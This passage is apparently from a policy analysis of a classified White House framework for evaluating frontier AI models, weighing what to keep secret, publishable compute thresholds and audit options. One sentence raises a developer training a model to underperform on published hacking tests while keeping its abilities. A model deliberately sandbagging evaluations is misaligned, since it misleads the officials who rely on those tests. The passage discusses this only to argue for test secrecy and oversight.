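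Companies' accounts make it very likely that the document exists. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a White House meeting about it on August 4, and that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. It is less certain that the document was finished on time, because *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that companies had come to review the "current draft".

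The voluntary reviews of leading models that Curi reported in October are also some evidence of a working procedure. But she described a process managed within Commerce, while the order assigns the framework to the Treasury, War and Homeland Security. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether this is the same process, with Commerce's testers doing the work, or an older one that continued.

### What to keep secret and what to publish

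The order makes the benchmarking process classified, for good reasons. If the government published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on them while leaving its real abilities intact. A foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks American officials fear most, and perhaps which ones their systems can't withstand. Developers may also show the government more of an unreleased model if they trust it to keep the details secret.

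These reasons are strongest for test questions and detailed results, and much weaker for the framework, which presumably covers matters such as how long a review lasts and who can see the model. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order doesn't classify the framework. An official replied that the White House doesn't have to share something with everyone just because it is unclassified. That is true, but it doesn't explain what harm publication would do.

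Keeping the framework private does cause problems. Large developers attended the August 4 meeting and smaller ones mostly didn't, so a startup may have to plan a release without knowing whether its model is covered. Fortune reported that smaller labs were unhappy about this. De Mooy adds that roughly 100 organizations had approved access to restricted models by early August, under unpublished criteria. A bank on that list could fix its systems before a competitor that wasn't on it. Outsiders can't check whether the officials who chose the list had sound reasons or favored a friend.

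De Mooy suggests copying export controls. For decades, the government has published limits for products such as encryption software and computer chips while keeping its assessment methods secret. A company can look up the limit to see whether it needs permission.

An equivalent number for AI is harder to choose. Biden's order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of computation in training, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, a tenth as much. A developer knows this figure before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A more efficient model can stay below the limit, and a developer can improve a model's hacking skills after training with comparatively little computation. A score on a secret hacking test is closer to what officials care about, but the developer can't know it in advance.

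The government could publish a computing threshold and a plain description of worrying abilities so that developers know when to contact it, then use a classified test to decide whether a model is covered. It could also publish the maximum length of a review, the possible outcomes, the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and the number of models reviewed each year without revealing much to a rival government.

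### Checks on classified tests

Some of the evidence should stay secret even if the government publishes all of this. People with security clearances can examine it and tell the public whether the process works, without describing the tests.

Inspectors general, who audit departments from inside, are the most practical choice. They can read classified files, interview staff and compare the evaluators' last draft with the version that reached the secretary. In their first report, they could answer simple questions, such as whether the benchmark exists, how many models it has covered, and whether any review ran past 30 days. However, the law lets the secretaries of all three lead departments stop certain audits on national security grounds, though Congress must then be told. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025. A joint audit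 by the inspectors general of all three departments would be harder to block quietly and would suit a task the departments share.

Congressional briefings are faster, since members of the intelligence and armed services committees can hear classified results within days. They can also threaten an agency's budget if they dislike the answers. But members hear what officials choose to tell them, few have staff who could spot a badly designed test, and they can't repeat most of what they hear in public. They would learn more by asking for the same table every three months, listing each model's name, review dates, result and any decision that went against the evaluators' advice. De Mooy would require officials to notify an inspector general or Congress if they failed to report, and would let the program expire if the failures continued.

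Auditors and members of Congress can't easily judge whether a test measures what it is supposed to. That takes outside scientists who hold security clearances and don't work for the agency or a developer. Scientists like these have advised the government on nuclear weapons and other secret defense questions since 1960 through JASON, a group made up mostly of academics. Three or four specialists could repeat a sample of the tests each year and publish a short statement on whether the methods were sound. They would be hard to find, because many of the best candidates earn money from AI companies and clearances can take months. A former tester with a current clearance could start sooner, though she shouldn't review her own work.
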